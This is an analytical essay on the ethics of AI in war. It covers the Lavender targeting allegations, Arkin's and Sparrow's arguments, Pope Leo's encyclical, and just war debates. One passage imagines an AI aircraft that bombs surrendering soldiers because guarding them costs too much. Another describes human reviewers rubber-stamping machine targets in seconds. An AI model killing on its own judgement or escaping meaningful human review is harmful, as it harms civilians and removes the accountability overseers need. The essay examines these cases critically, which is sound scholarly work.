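### Reports from Gaza and the army's denial

In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site *Local Call* published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender that scored residents of Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. They said it had marked about 37,000 people at its peak, the figure that Bishop Hartley cited in the House of Lords that month. They also said the army approved the system for wide use after an internal check of several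 hundred names found it was right about 90% of the time.

One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, and described his contribution as nothing more than a stamp of approval. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The review would take 14,800 hours at 24 minutes per name, the pace of the careful officer in the earlier example of rocket launchers.

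The kind of check matters as much as its length. Confirming that the target is male catches the error when the software has marked a woman, but not when it has marked a male relative of a militant, a policeman whose movements look similar, or a man who has been given a militant's old phone. If one in ten of the wrongly marked people were women, *c* would be 0.1, and 3,330 of 3,700 wrong names would pass the check. This is an illustration, not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

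The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

The officers were anonymous, and outsiders have not been able to inspect the system or its logs, so the review times remain allegations. The army's statement about its directives does not contradict those times, since soldiers can break a rule or follow it in 20 seconds. Its denial that such a system exists contradicts the officers more directly, but is hard to reconcile with a public lecture in 2023, in which the head of an AI centre in Israel's signals intelligence unit described using machine learning to find new suspects who resembled known ones. The evidence for the software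 is therefore better than the evidence for how long a typical officer spent on each name.

Concern about speed has since spread to American operations. Critics told a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Armies have also been slow to turn their general statements about human control into procedures. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, has published draft procedures for individual units because there is no formal doctrine on the subject yet.

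An army could measure *c* directly to find out whether its reviewers control anything. Airport security services already insert fictional images of weapons into screeners' X-rays and record how many the screeners notice. An army could similarly put false targets among the real recommendations, with safeguards to ensure that none reached a weapon. The rate at which reviewers reject recommendations is a poor substitute, because a reviewer who rejects one in a hundred may be using excellent software or may have stopped looking.

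## Do the arguments against delegating decisions to machines hold?

An army that tested its reviewers in this way might find that the software made fewer mistakes than they did. The army would then have to explain why a person should decide at all. Religious critics of delegation argue that machines have no conscience, that killing by calculation violates human dignity, that delegation leaves nobody responsible, and that it makes wars easier to start. Critics who make any of these arguments have to answer the American roboticist Ronald Arkin's case for the machines.

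### Arkin's case for the machines

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin starts with why soldiers commit war crimes. They want revenge for dead friends, their superiors press for a high body count, they are young and badly trained, or they have learned to call the enemy by dehumanizing names. Arkin, whose research the US Army partly funded, thinks robots could avoid most of this.

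Arkin's best point is that a robot need not protect itself. Suppose a car drives fast towards a checkpoint. A guard has a few seconds to decide whether it carries a bomb or a family, and if he guesses wrong he may die. A robot can let the car come close, because the army would risk a machine rather than a soldier. Arkin adds that engineers can build machines without fear or anger, and without the human habit of fitting new information to existing beliefs. He blames that habit for the cruiser USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, with 290 people on board. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's own system recorded it climbing.

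Arkin says armies might have a moral duty to use robots if they eventually obeyed the laws of war better than soldiers do. He is more cautious than his critics sometimes suggest. He expects success "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow, well-defined situations. He supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, and he insists that a human must always bear responsibility. But he doubts that anyone could enforce a ban, and recalls that Pope Innocent II banned the crossbow in 1139. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls his argument by far the most compelling of its kind, but describes parts of his design as dated.

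The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow replies in *Robots and respect* that "better than humans" is the wrong standard, because it relies on a controversial and essentially consequentialist view, which judges acts by their results. He is right about particular unlawful attacks, since a soldier who shoots a prisoner cannot excuse himself by showing that other soldiers shoot more prisoners. But when an army chooses between weapons, the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires it to take feasible precautions to minimise harm to civilians, and this involves roughly the comparison that Arkin makes. Religious opponents of delegation therefore need to show that it can be wrong even when it saves lives.

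### No conscience, no judgement

Leo makes the argument from conscience in paragraph 198 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. In outline:

1. A decision to kill someone, or to do anything else to them that nobody can undo, requires moral judgement.
2. Moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person.
3. Artificial systems have none of these.
4. Therefore nobody may entrust such decisions to artificial systems.

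"Moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation," he writes in the passage that the American bishops' conference (USCCB) quotes in its guide. He can support the third premise with paragraph 99, which Leo XIV repeated in his October address. According to that paragraph, artificial intelligences have no body, do not feel joy or pain, and do not know from experience what love or responsibility means.

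Researchers have tested a related but different claim, that machines reason badly about morals. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) used dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis should consider. Earlier researchers had asked language models for open-ended answers and found that the answers missed many of the points on the checklists. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write checklists too. In a sample of 100 cases, the checklists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had listed and included many relevant points that the philosophers had left out.

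That result is evidence against the claim that machines cannot notice moral considerations. But Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, scored 86%, better than one of the three leading models. Listing considerations may be easy, or the automated marking may have inflated the scores. A commander also has to weigh considerations against each other.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) studied how models weigh wrongs against each other. They asked five models which of two wrongs, such as cruelty, disloyalty or desecration, was worse. A ranking of wrongs by seriousness must be consistent, so if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A must be worse than C. In their illustration, a model must choose between three military targets. Hitting the first would make civilians watch soldiers die, the second would damage an ally's tanks, and the third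 would destroy a religious site. If the model ranks the three in a circle, it cannot have been choosing the least serious wrong each time, however well it explains each choice.

The models' choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of 60 sets of questions, but followed one decisively in only 8. Changing which option came first altered the ranking, or the way the choices failed to fit one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When the researchers averaged all the answers, four of the five models appeared to share a sensible moral hierarchy that was mostly absent from the separate sets. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them look worse, and people's moral choices also shift with the order of the options. Still, an army would want to know that its targeting software gave the same answer regardless of that order.

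Better results on such tests would not be enough for Leo. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked with Google DeepMind on a paper in *Nature*, distinguishes moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them because of the considerations that matter). He told UAB Reporter (2026) that he does not think current systems have moral competence but that future ones might. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the danger as a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. Leo asks for more than moral competence, since a system could respond reliably to the right considerations and still feel no guilt.

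The first premise is therefore the most open to attack. If a machine reliably did what a conscientious officer would have done, it is not obvious why its lack of a conscience should matter to anyone it spared. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, goes further and argues that the values behind the rule of law require automating it. One of those values is treating like cases alike, whatever the official feels. An officer's conscience may be badly formed, and he may not recognize foreigners as people.

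The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser give the best secular defence of the premise. They hold that moral judgement cannot be written as a set of rules, and that even a machine that did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons. They compare such a machine to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but cannot grasp why killing is serious. Most people would object to an army with a policy of recruiting such men, even if their record was spotless.

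The comparison is persuasive up to a point. Part of the unease about the sociopath is surely a fear of what he will do next, and testing might remove that fear with a machine. The commander who sends the weapon could also be the one acting for the right reasons. Purves and his colleagues accept that their objection could be outweighed if autonomous weapons were much better than soldiers at avoiding moral and practical mistakes, but Leo makes no such exception.

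### Killed by a calculation

The dignity argument concerns the person who dies:

1. Every human being has a worth that anyone who uses force against them must acknowledge, even when they are a lawful target.
2. When a weapon kills on the output of a calculation, nobody acknowledges the worth of that person.
3. Such a killing therefore wrongs the victim, however accurate the weapon was.

According to Human Rights Watch, Francis and Leo both argued that handing lethal decisions to algorithms degrades human dignity. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, notes that debates about AI weapons often center on this claim. Francis's appeal to mercy in the scoring of prisoners rests on a similar idea, that people are more than the facts on record about them.

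One objection is that a missile is no more respectful than an autonomous weapon. A man killed in his sleep by a cruise missile gains nothing from an officer having chosen the building. Jenkins and Purves, who object to autonomous weapons on other grounds, make this point in *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow's article of the same name. They call the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. They also suggest that if an army may send soldiers to do something, sending machines that would kill fewer civilians can be just as respectful.

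Sparrow had already conceded that the dignity argument has weaker foundations than many campaigners assume, though he thought it strong enough to support a prohibition. His defence relies on what the use of a weapon expresses. Soldiers are forbidden to mutilate enemy corpses because doing so expresses contempt, even though it cannot hurt the dead. Using a machine to select and kill people may also express contempt for them, whether or not they know how they are being killed.

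The missile objection succeeds if dignity concerns only what happens to the victim, because the explosion is the same whether a person or a machine chose the target. The objection is weaker if dignity concerns what the killers owe the victim. An officer who fires at a barracks has considered that building and judged that the people inside are soldiers she may attack. In 2007 Sparrow described a planned American munition that would search 33 square miles for air defences and armoured vehicles. An officer who released it would have considered a type of target and an area, but nobody would have considered the crew of the vehicle it found.

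Gunners who shell a wood because they believe an infantry company is in it do not know whom they will kill, and neither does an officer who launches an autonomous munition. The difference is one of degree, and it shrinks as the search area and time get smaller. The dignity argument therefore works best against weapons that search for people across a wide area. It is a poor reason to ban a weapon that searches a single field for a tank for five minutes, unless one is also prepared to give up a good deal of artillery.

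The argument from dignity protects enemy soldiers more clearly than it protects civilians, although religious statements usually focus on civilians. Suppose a commander can attack a town with a strike she directs herself, which will probably kill ten residents, or with an autonomous weapon, which will probably kill six. The residents would presumably choose the autonomous weapon, and it would be strange to overrule them out of respect for their dignity. The case is different for enemy soldiers, because both attacks are meant to kill them.

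### Nobody to blame

Andreas Matthias, a philosopher of technology, coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made it an argument against autonomous weapons. He imagined an aircraft, directed by an advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The machine has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow asked whom a court should try for the bombing.

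1. An army may fight only with weapons for whose killings someone can fairly answer.
2. The programmer cannot fairly answer, because a machine that learns may do things he could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot, because her orders did not determine the machine's choice.
4. The machine cannot, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
5. Using such machines in war is therefore wrong.

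Sparrow defends the first premise by saying that killing people without anyone being answerable treats them "like vermin". He thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. For the second premise, he compares the programmer to parents, who aren't responsible for what their children do after leaving home. He allows that someone might insist on punishing the commander anyway, but says this would replace an injustice to the victims with an injustice to her.

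Campaigners often apply Sparrow's argument about a responsibility gap to weapons he excluded from it. His argument was about future machines that form and revise their own aims. He compared existing autonomous weapons to long-range artillery, whose shells may land in the wrong place, and wrote that whoever decides to fire such a weapon remains responsible for it. The same is true of a munition that attacks whatever matches a fixed profile of a tank.

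Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that the idea of the future machine is incoherent. If the machine only carries out what people built into it, those people are responsible, and if it really makes decisions, it should be responsible for them itself. Sparrow had anticipated a similar objection and answered it by comparing the machine to a child soldier. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes choices that his commander does not control, yet nobody should punish him as an adult. Sparrow thinks machines could likewise become too independent for their commanders to answer for them while still lacking the moral understanding to answer for themselves.

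The comparison is a good reply to Robillard, but it also suggests a way to close the gap. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese warlord Thomas Lubanga of conscripting children and using them to fight. The judges did not have to hold him responsible for every shot the children fired, because using them was itself the crime. A treaty could likewise make it a crime to release weapons whose choices nobody can foresee, on the grounds that doing so is reckless. Someone would then be to blame for releasing them.

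*The Start Button Problem* (2025) links the commander to the outcome more directly. It argues that a machine is not an agent, so the person who chose to activate it still controls it in the sense that matters, because nothing would have happened otherwise. Rabbinic and Islamic law treat instruments that cannot refuse in a broadly similar way. But activating a weapon shows only that the commander is responsible for something. Suppose she had excellent evidence that the aircraft spared prisoners, and it did so on 999 missions before bombing some on the next. It would be harsh to punish her as if she had ordered the massacre. Yet if she did nothing wrong, there is still no one responsible for the deaths.

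Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, because the general who signs knows what she is taking on. She would also have a strong reason not to deploy a weapon she had doubts about. The proposal helps the relatives less, because they would learn whom to blame but not why the men had died.

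States can also bear some of the responsibility. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, a state answers for all acts by members of its armed forces and may owe compensation when they break the rules. Compensation helps the families whether or not any officer was at fault, but the taxpayers who fund it did not release the weapon. Together, commanders, volunteers and states can take on most of the responsibility that Sparrow thought was missing. This still leaves deaths that careful people could not have foreseen. Sparrow accepts that such accidents happen in every war and objects only to weapons for which they are typical, so his conclusion depends partly on how predictable the machines turn out to be.

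He also doubted that human approval would solve the problem for long, because armies that wait for it will lose to armies that do not. A similar question arises when a pilot fires because a computer has labelled an aircraft hostile, since she is relying on the computer's judgement.

Religion News Service's *AI will make war worse, Pope Leo warns* quotes Leo's demand for a chain of responsibility that is "identifiable and verifiable". His demand assumes that human beings always remain responsible, even if they can hide it, so he does not need to prove that the gap is unavoidable. A gap in the records is then something people have done wrong, and an army could avoid it by keeping better records. This form of the argument supports strict rules more readily than a ban.

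#### Legal personhood

In October Leo XIV objected to proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personality. He said this risked obscuring human responsibility and leaving victims to confront a faceless entity. A parliament could close the responsibility gap in law by declaring that a weapon or a scoring system answers for its own acts, but Sparrow's fourth premise explains why the victims would be no better off. A court could order the machine's destruction, but it would have punished nobody, and the people who built and used the machine could cite the verdict in their defense. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* examines this premise at length, including whether a robot could respond to blame.

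Compensation is a harder case for Leo. Companies are also legal persons, and almost as faceless, but a victim often does better suing a company than trying to prove which engineer made the mistake. A benefits system with legal personality and compulsory insurance might pay wrongly refused claimants quickly. But a law could require the agency to carry that insurance without making its software a legal person. Leo's conclusion is therefore sound on practical grounds and doesn't depend on his views about what machines are.

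It would need those views if machines could suffer. Sparrow thinks that a machine that could suffer would meet his condition for responsibility but would also have moral claims on people, so an army that sent it into battle would again be risking a soldier's life. A law that denied such a machine any standing would be unjust. Leo rules out the possibility of machine suffering from the start.

### Wars that cost less to start

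Tomasi used the threshold argument at the CCW in 2014, and Leo repeats it when he says he fears that autonomous weapons will make war "more feasible and less subject to human control".

1. Governments hesitate to go to war partly because their own soldiers will die.
2. Autonomous weapons reduce the number of soldiers at risk.
3. Governments that have them will therefore start more wars, some of them unjust.
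4. States should not adopt weapons that have this effect.

The claim that autonomous weapons make countries more willing to start wars is mostly a prediction, and there is little evidence for it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that studies suggest countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can rely on autonomous systems. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke (2015) surveyed Americans and found more support for using force with drones than with ground troops. But drones have human pilots, and a cabinet deciding on war faces pressures that survey respondents do not.

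A critic can also say that the argument would count equally against body armour, field hospitals and cruise missiles. These all reduce the number of soldiers who die, and nobody wants to take them away to make politicians more cautious about war. A government owes its soldiers protection. Cheap autonomous weapons might also prevent a war by helping a small country deter a large one. Defenders of the argument can reply that armour protects soldiers who still have to go to war, whereas machines might eventually replace them. A leader who didn't have to send anyone would lose one of the few reasons for restraint that don't depend on good character.

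The threshold argument is also the most direct answer to Arkin, because he compares conduct within a war and it concerns the number of wars. Suppose autonomous weapons reduce civilian deaths in each war by a share *g* and increase the number of wars by a share *r*. Total civilian deaths are then multiplied by

(1 + *r*)(1 − *g*),

which is more than 1 whenever *r* is greater than *g*/(1 − *g*). If the machines save 30% of the civilians who would have died in each war, a rise of 43% in the number of wars cancels the gain. If they save half, the number of wars would have to double. Nobody has reliable figures for either quantity. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) leaves open whether such weapons would make wars worse or less bad, which is about as far as the evidence goes.

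### Giving judgement to a machine that may not judge

One phrase in paragraph 198 seems to conflict with the paragraph's own prohibition. Leo wants people to work at "instilling, as far as possible, values and sound judgment" into the artificial systems they build, which Arkin might well say is the aim of his own research programme. If moral judgement involves conscience, and machines have none, it is not clear what engineers are supposed to instil. But if they can instil sound judgment, the reason for the prohibition looks weaker.

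The simplest way to reconcile the two is to let the machine refuse an order to attack. A drone that an officer has ordered to strike a building might detect a red cross on the roof and decline to fire until she has looked again. The software would be using something like sound judgement, but a person would still have to make the decision to kill. Arkin lists armies' reluctance to give robots a right to refuse orders among the objections to his own proposal, so military commanders may find the pope's position harder to accept on this point than roboticists would.

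A machine's refusal to fire can also kill people. If a missile defence system mistakes an incoming rocket for an airliner and doesn't fire, people in the town below may die. Leo's rule covers "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions", so an operator would have to be able to override the refusal. She might not manage that in the few seconds available, so the arrangement works better for planned attacks than for emergencies.

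AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that machines that are both generally intelligent and good must be able to make their own moral judgements, because nobody can list in advance what goodness will require in every situation. If that is right, engineers can follow Leo's advice fully only by building the kind of artificial moral agent whose authority he rejects. He could answer that "as far as possible" limits the advice, and that a machine acquires only a useful likeness of judgement. That answer is consistent, but it means that "judgment" has a weaker sense in one part of the paragraph than in another.

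Success in instilling values could also weaken the human control that the encyclical demands, because people may stop checking a system that usually behaves decently. Leo insists on an identifiable chain of responsibility, so the machine's good behaviour at least does not excuse the people behind it. The findings of Wasson and colleagues are a reason to test whether a system has the values its engineers believe they have instilled.

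### Which arguments would survive better machines?

Church statements often mix these four arguments with the simpler complaint that machines will mistake civilians for soldiers. That complaint is reasonable today, but it would no longer hold if the machines became accurate enough. Technical progress would affect the four arguments in different ways.

| Argument | Does it need a religious premise? | What it supports | Effect of better machines |
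|---|---|---|---|
| Conscience | Only to make the ban permanent | A ban in principle | Accuracy is irrelevant; real moral competence would undermine the secular version |
| Dignity | No | A ban in principle, mainly on weapons that hunt people | Accuracy is irrelevant |
| Responsibility | No | A ban on weapons nobody can predict, and strict rules for the rest | Predictability weakens it; independence strengthens it |
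| Threshold | No | A treaty, as a matter of policy | Makes it stronger |
| Mistaken targets | No | A moratorium | Removes it |

A Christian may base human dignity on the belief that God made people in his image, but a follower of Kant can reach the second argument from the duty never to treat a person merely as a means. Sparrow argues from that kind of respect without mentioning God. The threshold argument requires only a dislike of unnecessary wars. Unusually, it becomes more serious as the technology improves, because a government has more reason to be confident of its chances in a war when its machines work.

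Religion changes the conscience argument in two ways. First, it can make the objection to machines permanent. A secular philosopher such as May can say that machines lack moral competence now without ruling out that they could gain it later, whereas the Vatican holds that moral responsibility belongs to human persons by nature. Anyone who accepts the Vatican's view has no reason to wait for better tests, but others will want to know what conscience consists of and why only a living body could have it. The encyclical lists things machines do not experience, but this does not prove that the difference between machines and humans must last.

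The second is strictness. Most secular versions of the conscience and dignity arguments give a strong reason against delegation, but one that saving enough lives could outweigh. If an autonomous weapon would spare 5,000 civilians in a siege, Purves and his colleagues could accept its use with regret. Leo could not, because Catholic moral teaching holds that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences, and he says without qualification that entrusting lethal decisions to machines "is not permissible". Secular people also treat a few rules as absolute, such as the ban on torture. They would need a reason to treat delegation the same way, and the arguments above support a strong presumption against it but not quite an absolute rule.

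## Can the use of AI in war be just?

Leo's absolute rule applies to armies that let a machine decide to kill. Much military AI formally leaves that decision to a person, and believers disagree about whether such AI can make a war more just. Some think a careful army may use it, and a few think it has a duty to. Pacifists answer that a war with better targeting is still wrong. Leo complicated the dispute when he wrote, in the same encyclical, that the theory Christians have traditionally used to judge wars is "outdated".

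### The conditions of a just war

Just war theory sets conditions for going to war and separate conditions for fighting it. In the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of Catholic teaching, the theory allows a state to go to war only against an aggressor whose damage is lasting, grave and certain. Every other means of stopping the aggressor must have proved impractical or ineffective, and the defence must have a serious chance of success and must not cause worse evils than it removes. Legitimate public authorities must judge whether these conditions are met. During the war, soldiers may not target civilians, and any incidental harm to civilians must be proportionate to the military gain. None of these conditions requires religious belief. A critic of the encyclical notes in Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* (2026) that Cicero stated several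 of the principles before Augustine did.

An army can follow the rules on fighting even in a war its government had no right to start. An officer who studies each suggested target for 24 minutes may spare many civilians, but her care does not give the war a just cause.

AI can also affect the decision to go to war, because governments may use it to predict attacks. Leo warns in paragraph 198 that AI risks "transforming defense into threat prediction". Suppose, for example, that a hostile neighbour prepares an attack in 10 weeks out of 1,000. A warning system detects nine of those preparations and raises a false alarm in only 2% of the other 990 weeks, or about 20 times. Only nine of its roughly 29 alarms are real, so a government that bombed its neighbour after every alarm would be wrong about two times in three, even though the system seems very accurate. Such an alarm might justify putting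 troops on alert or telephoning the neighbour's government, but it falls far short of the certainty that the Catechism requires.

### What paragraph 192 says

Leo wrote that it is important to "reaffirm" that just war theory "is now outdated". His reason was that people have too often used it to justify "any kind of war". He made an exception for "the right to self-defense in the strictest sense", so he is not a pacifist in the usual meaning of the word.

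"Reaffirm" implies that the Church had already said this. The critic in Word on Fire objects that Leo's only authority is a footnote to Pope Francis's encyclical *Fratelli Tutti* (2020). In the encyclical, Francis wrote that it is very difficult to invoke the old criteria today, and added in a note that "we no longer uphold" Augustine's concept of just war. He was blunter in March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when he told Patriarch Kirill of Moscow that one can no longer speak of "holy war" or "just war", according to Catholic Outlook's *The “Just War” and the Recent Popes*.

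Leo explains further what he meant in a footnote, which appears in the extracts published by CCJR (2026), an association of centres for Jewish-Christian studies. He notes that the Catechism allows military defence under rigorous conditions, and warns that people easily interpret this right too broadly, for example to justify "preventive" attacks. Five paragraphs later, he objects that autonomous weapons make war more feasible and so violate the principle that force must be a last resort in legitimate self-defence. That principle is one of the conditions of just war theory.

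The following table compares the traditional theory with Leo's text. The entries for paragraph 192 are partly interpretation, because he does not discuss these cases.

| Use of force | Traditional theory | Paragraph 192 and its footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Repelling an invasion | Permitted, if the other conditions hold | Permitted, if the Catechism's conditions hold |
| Destroying missiles that an enemy is about to launch | Many theorists permit it | Unclear; it depends on how strict "the strictest sense" is |
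| Bombing a factory that might arm an enemy in two years | Most theorists reject it, though governments have defended such attacks | Rejected |
| Sending troops to stop a massacre abroad | Permitted in some cases | Unclear; Leo mentions only self-defence |

### How Catholics have interpreted it

Early reports took the sentence as a clean break with earlier teaching. Aleteia (2026), a Catholic news site, wrote on the day of publication that no earlier pope had said so plainly that just war theory "has run its course". Daily Sabah's *Pope Leo declares ‘just war’ theory outdated in Vatican document* (2026) reported that Pope Leo had "upended" a long-standing teaching.

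The moral theologian Tobias Winright considers this reading inaccurate. In Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?*, he notes that Leo applies the principles of last resort, proportionality, just cause and civilian immunity to AI weapons. The Catholic philosophers Edward Feser and Gregory Reichberg make the same point. Feser concludes that Leo rejects only using the principles to permit war for purposes other than strict defence. Anna Rowlands, a theologian who took part in the encyclical's launch, described the result as "just war theory plus" in an interview for Catholic News Service's *Encyclical* (2026). She says Leo keeps the tradition but adds criteria, such as time for moral judgement, for an age of fast and impersonal weapons.

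This reading fits the rest of the encyclical better than the idea of a clean break. But it does not fully explain why Leo called the theory itself outdated, when he could have said that politicians abuse it. WNYC's *Pope Leo says war with Iran is not a 'just war'* reports that he later explained to journalists that the theory "comes from centuries past when we couldn't imagine the weapons" that exist now. Uren (2026), in *Why 'just war' has given way to total war*, similarly argues that the idea collapses once whole nations fight and civilians become targets. Yet the theory's ban on attacking civilians is a reason to condemn such wars. Armies that ignore the ban are at fault, but their violations do not make it obsolete.

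Leo's critics think he has discarded a useful framework in the just war tradition. An article in The Washington Stand, an American conservative Christian outlet, says the tradition was designed to make war harder to justify. The historian of philosophy John Rist, interviewed in *From Augustine to Auschwitz* (Pentin, 2026), defends it with examples from the fall of Rome to the Second World War. The critic in Word on Fire repeats the scholar Daniel Mahoney's charge of "functional pacifism" and says that Leo implies a moral equivalence between the two sides in a war. He contrasts Russia, which attacks civilians and has abducted Ukrainian children, with Ukraine. The charge of equivalence is too strong, because a right to self-defence already separates the defender from the invader. But the critic has a point about Leo's preferred tools, because dialogue and forgiveness do not tell a government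 what to do when it is invaded.

#### The cardinals in June

Leo put the subject before 178 cardinals at a meeting in Rome on 26 and 27 June. *From aggression to response to aggression* (Kurian, 2026) reports that Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the Vatican's doctrine department, told them that both the notion of legitimate defence and its use need clarifying. According to Catholic Culture's *DDF prefect condemns just-war justifications for preventive wars*, he complained that leaders justify preventive wars by citing "unproven preparatory actions for external aggression", and named Gaza, Lebanon and Ukraine. He added that nobody can call the destruction of entire cities a proportionate defence. His complaint about unproven preparations applies equally to a government that relies on software to predict an attack.

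Catholic News Service's *Cardinals describe candid discussions on war, synodality at Pope Leo's consistory* quotes Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington as saying that the Church has come to recognise that "basically no war is just", but that military force is sometimes "morally legitimate". The difference could matter in practice, because a government that calls its war just may feel entitled to pursue it to victory, whereas a right of defence lasts only as long as the threat. McElroy also said that governments treat the old criteria as elastic. The word "proportionate", which some cardinals preferred, is elastic too, so changing the term will not by itself stop the abuse.

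Cardinal Tarcisio Isao Kikuchi of Tokyo said some participants wanted a collective statement in support of Leo. The cardinals set the idea aside because not all of them were present. In his closing address, Leo did not mention just war by name but said the subject needed further work "with necessary theological and pastoral rigor", according to National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV Closes Consistory With Appeal to Help World* (2026). The review was still under way in November, when Mathis's *Is the Catholic Church's just-war theory obsolete?* (2026) described the search for a "successor theory".

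#### The war in Iran

The American and Israeli war with Iran began in February 2026, and in April Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, used just war theory to defend it. Mike Johnson, the Southern Baptist Speaker of the House, also invoked the theory. An article in the Jesuit magazine America argues that neither man attended to the theory's principles, and that President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth have not even pretended to follow them.

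On 6 June, during a flight to Madrid, a journalist asked Leo about Vance's argument, and he replied, "There is no just war there" (Giangrave, 2026, *Pope Leo says war with Iran is not a 'just war'*). Leo seemed to be using a theory he had declared outdated in the encyclical he presented only 12 days earlier. He can be consistent if he meant that the war fails even by the standard its defenders chose. But a theory that can show a war to be unjust still has some use, which supports Winright's reading.

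The dispute with the White House also shows why Leo distrusts the theory. Its conditions leave the judgement to the public authorities who want the war. They also hold the intelligence, so citizens can seldom check whether a threat was certain or whether diplomacy had failed. AI could make checking even harder if a government cites a classified prediction.

### A Catholic case for military AI

Craig Albert, a Catholic who directs graduate programmes in intelligence and security at Augusta University in Georgia, answered the encyclical in July 2026 in *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI* (Albert, 2026). He accepts Leo's ban on entrusting lethal decisions to machines, but rejects the idea that just war theory is outdated, because aggressors still exist and fighting them sometimes does less harm than refusing to fight.

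Albert argues that AI under human control could reduce that harm. It could identify targets more reliably, estimate civilian casualties better and detect civilians who have gathered around a target since an officer approved it. More precise strikes could also replace heavier bombardment. He also argues that authoritarian states and armed groups are adopting military AI without ethical limits, so a democracy that abstained would endanger the vulnerable people Leo wants to protect.

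He asks for five legally enforceable guardrails on armies' use of AI: meaningful human control, responsibility that auditors can trace, thorough testing, legal review, and oversight by democratic institutions. He wants Congress to define the terms in law and stop funding systems that do not comply. He also wants the United States to require these standards of its partners in arms purchases, intelligence sharing and joint operations.

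| Leo's requirement | Albert's proposal | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable person answers for the use of force | Audits, and consequences for decision-makers | Little |
| Time for moral judgement | A legal definition of meaningful human control | A minimum time, or a limit on the number of targets |
| Protection of civilians | Testing, legal review and harm assessment | Evidence that the software reduces harm in practice |
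| No delegation of lethal force | No fully autonomous weapons | A clear rule for weapons that a person only monitors |
| An international framework | Common standards among democracies | Limits on their adversaries |
| Force only as a last resort | Democratic oversight, at most | A rule on when a government may go to war |

Time is the hardest of these requirements for Albert. He lists a shorter "kill chain" among AI's possible benefits, but also warns that human oversight means little when people approve strikes mechanically under pressure. If software cuts the search for a rocket launcher from three hours to ten minutes, the army could give some of the saved time to the officer who must decide, or use all of it to attack more launchers. Albert sees a tendency toward the second in the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, which he says aims to speed up operations and envisions AI that "initiates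 actions with human monitoring". He calls this a step in the wrong direction.

He largely admits that his claim about civilians is a hope. He says there is too little evidence that AI reduces casualties, and that the wars in Gaza and Iran support Leo's warning. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center describe systems designed to detect passing civilians or the symbols on humanitarian sites and pause an attack. Such a system would fit Leo's rule well because it can prevent a killing but not order one. Whether total harm falls also depends on how many strikes an army carries out.

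An analysis from DKI APCSS (2026), a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, argues that a commander who refuses to use software that would have spared civilians "does not preserve moral innocence by abstention." This is a serious objection to a ban on all AI targeting, such as the one the World Council of Churches endorsed in June. It has less force against Leo, who allows a commander to use the software as long as a person makes the decision.

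Another problem with Albert's argument from adversaries is that the adversaries' own security scholars can make it too. Each side then builds faster because the other does, and this is the race Leo wants to prevent. Albert recognises this collective action problem, but standards among allies would not restrain the states he fears. Such standards might still be worth having, because they would protect the people the allies attack.

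Albert's guardrails mostly govern how an army fights, so they could not have settled the argument over Iran. A government could audit every algorithm, train every officer and still start a war without just cause.

### Why better targeting does not satisfy pacifists

The historic peace churches, including the Quakers, the Mennonites and the Church of the Brethren, reject the premise that Albert shares with just war theorists. English Quakers told King Charles II in 1661 that they "utterly deny all outward wars", whatever the purpose. The Mennonites' forerunners declared in the Schleitheim Confession of 1527 that Christians should not use the sword, although God had ordained it for rulers. The Church of the Brethren has taught since the 1930s that all war is sin.

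On this view, even a perfectly accurate weapon leaves the main moral problem unsolved, because it would prevent only accidental deaths and pacifists also object to intended ones. A conscript correctly identified by a drone is still a human being whom Christ told his followers to love. American evangelicals, whose 2019 principles allow for AI that makes war more discriminating, start from a different belief about whether anyone may kill that conscript.

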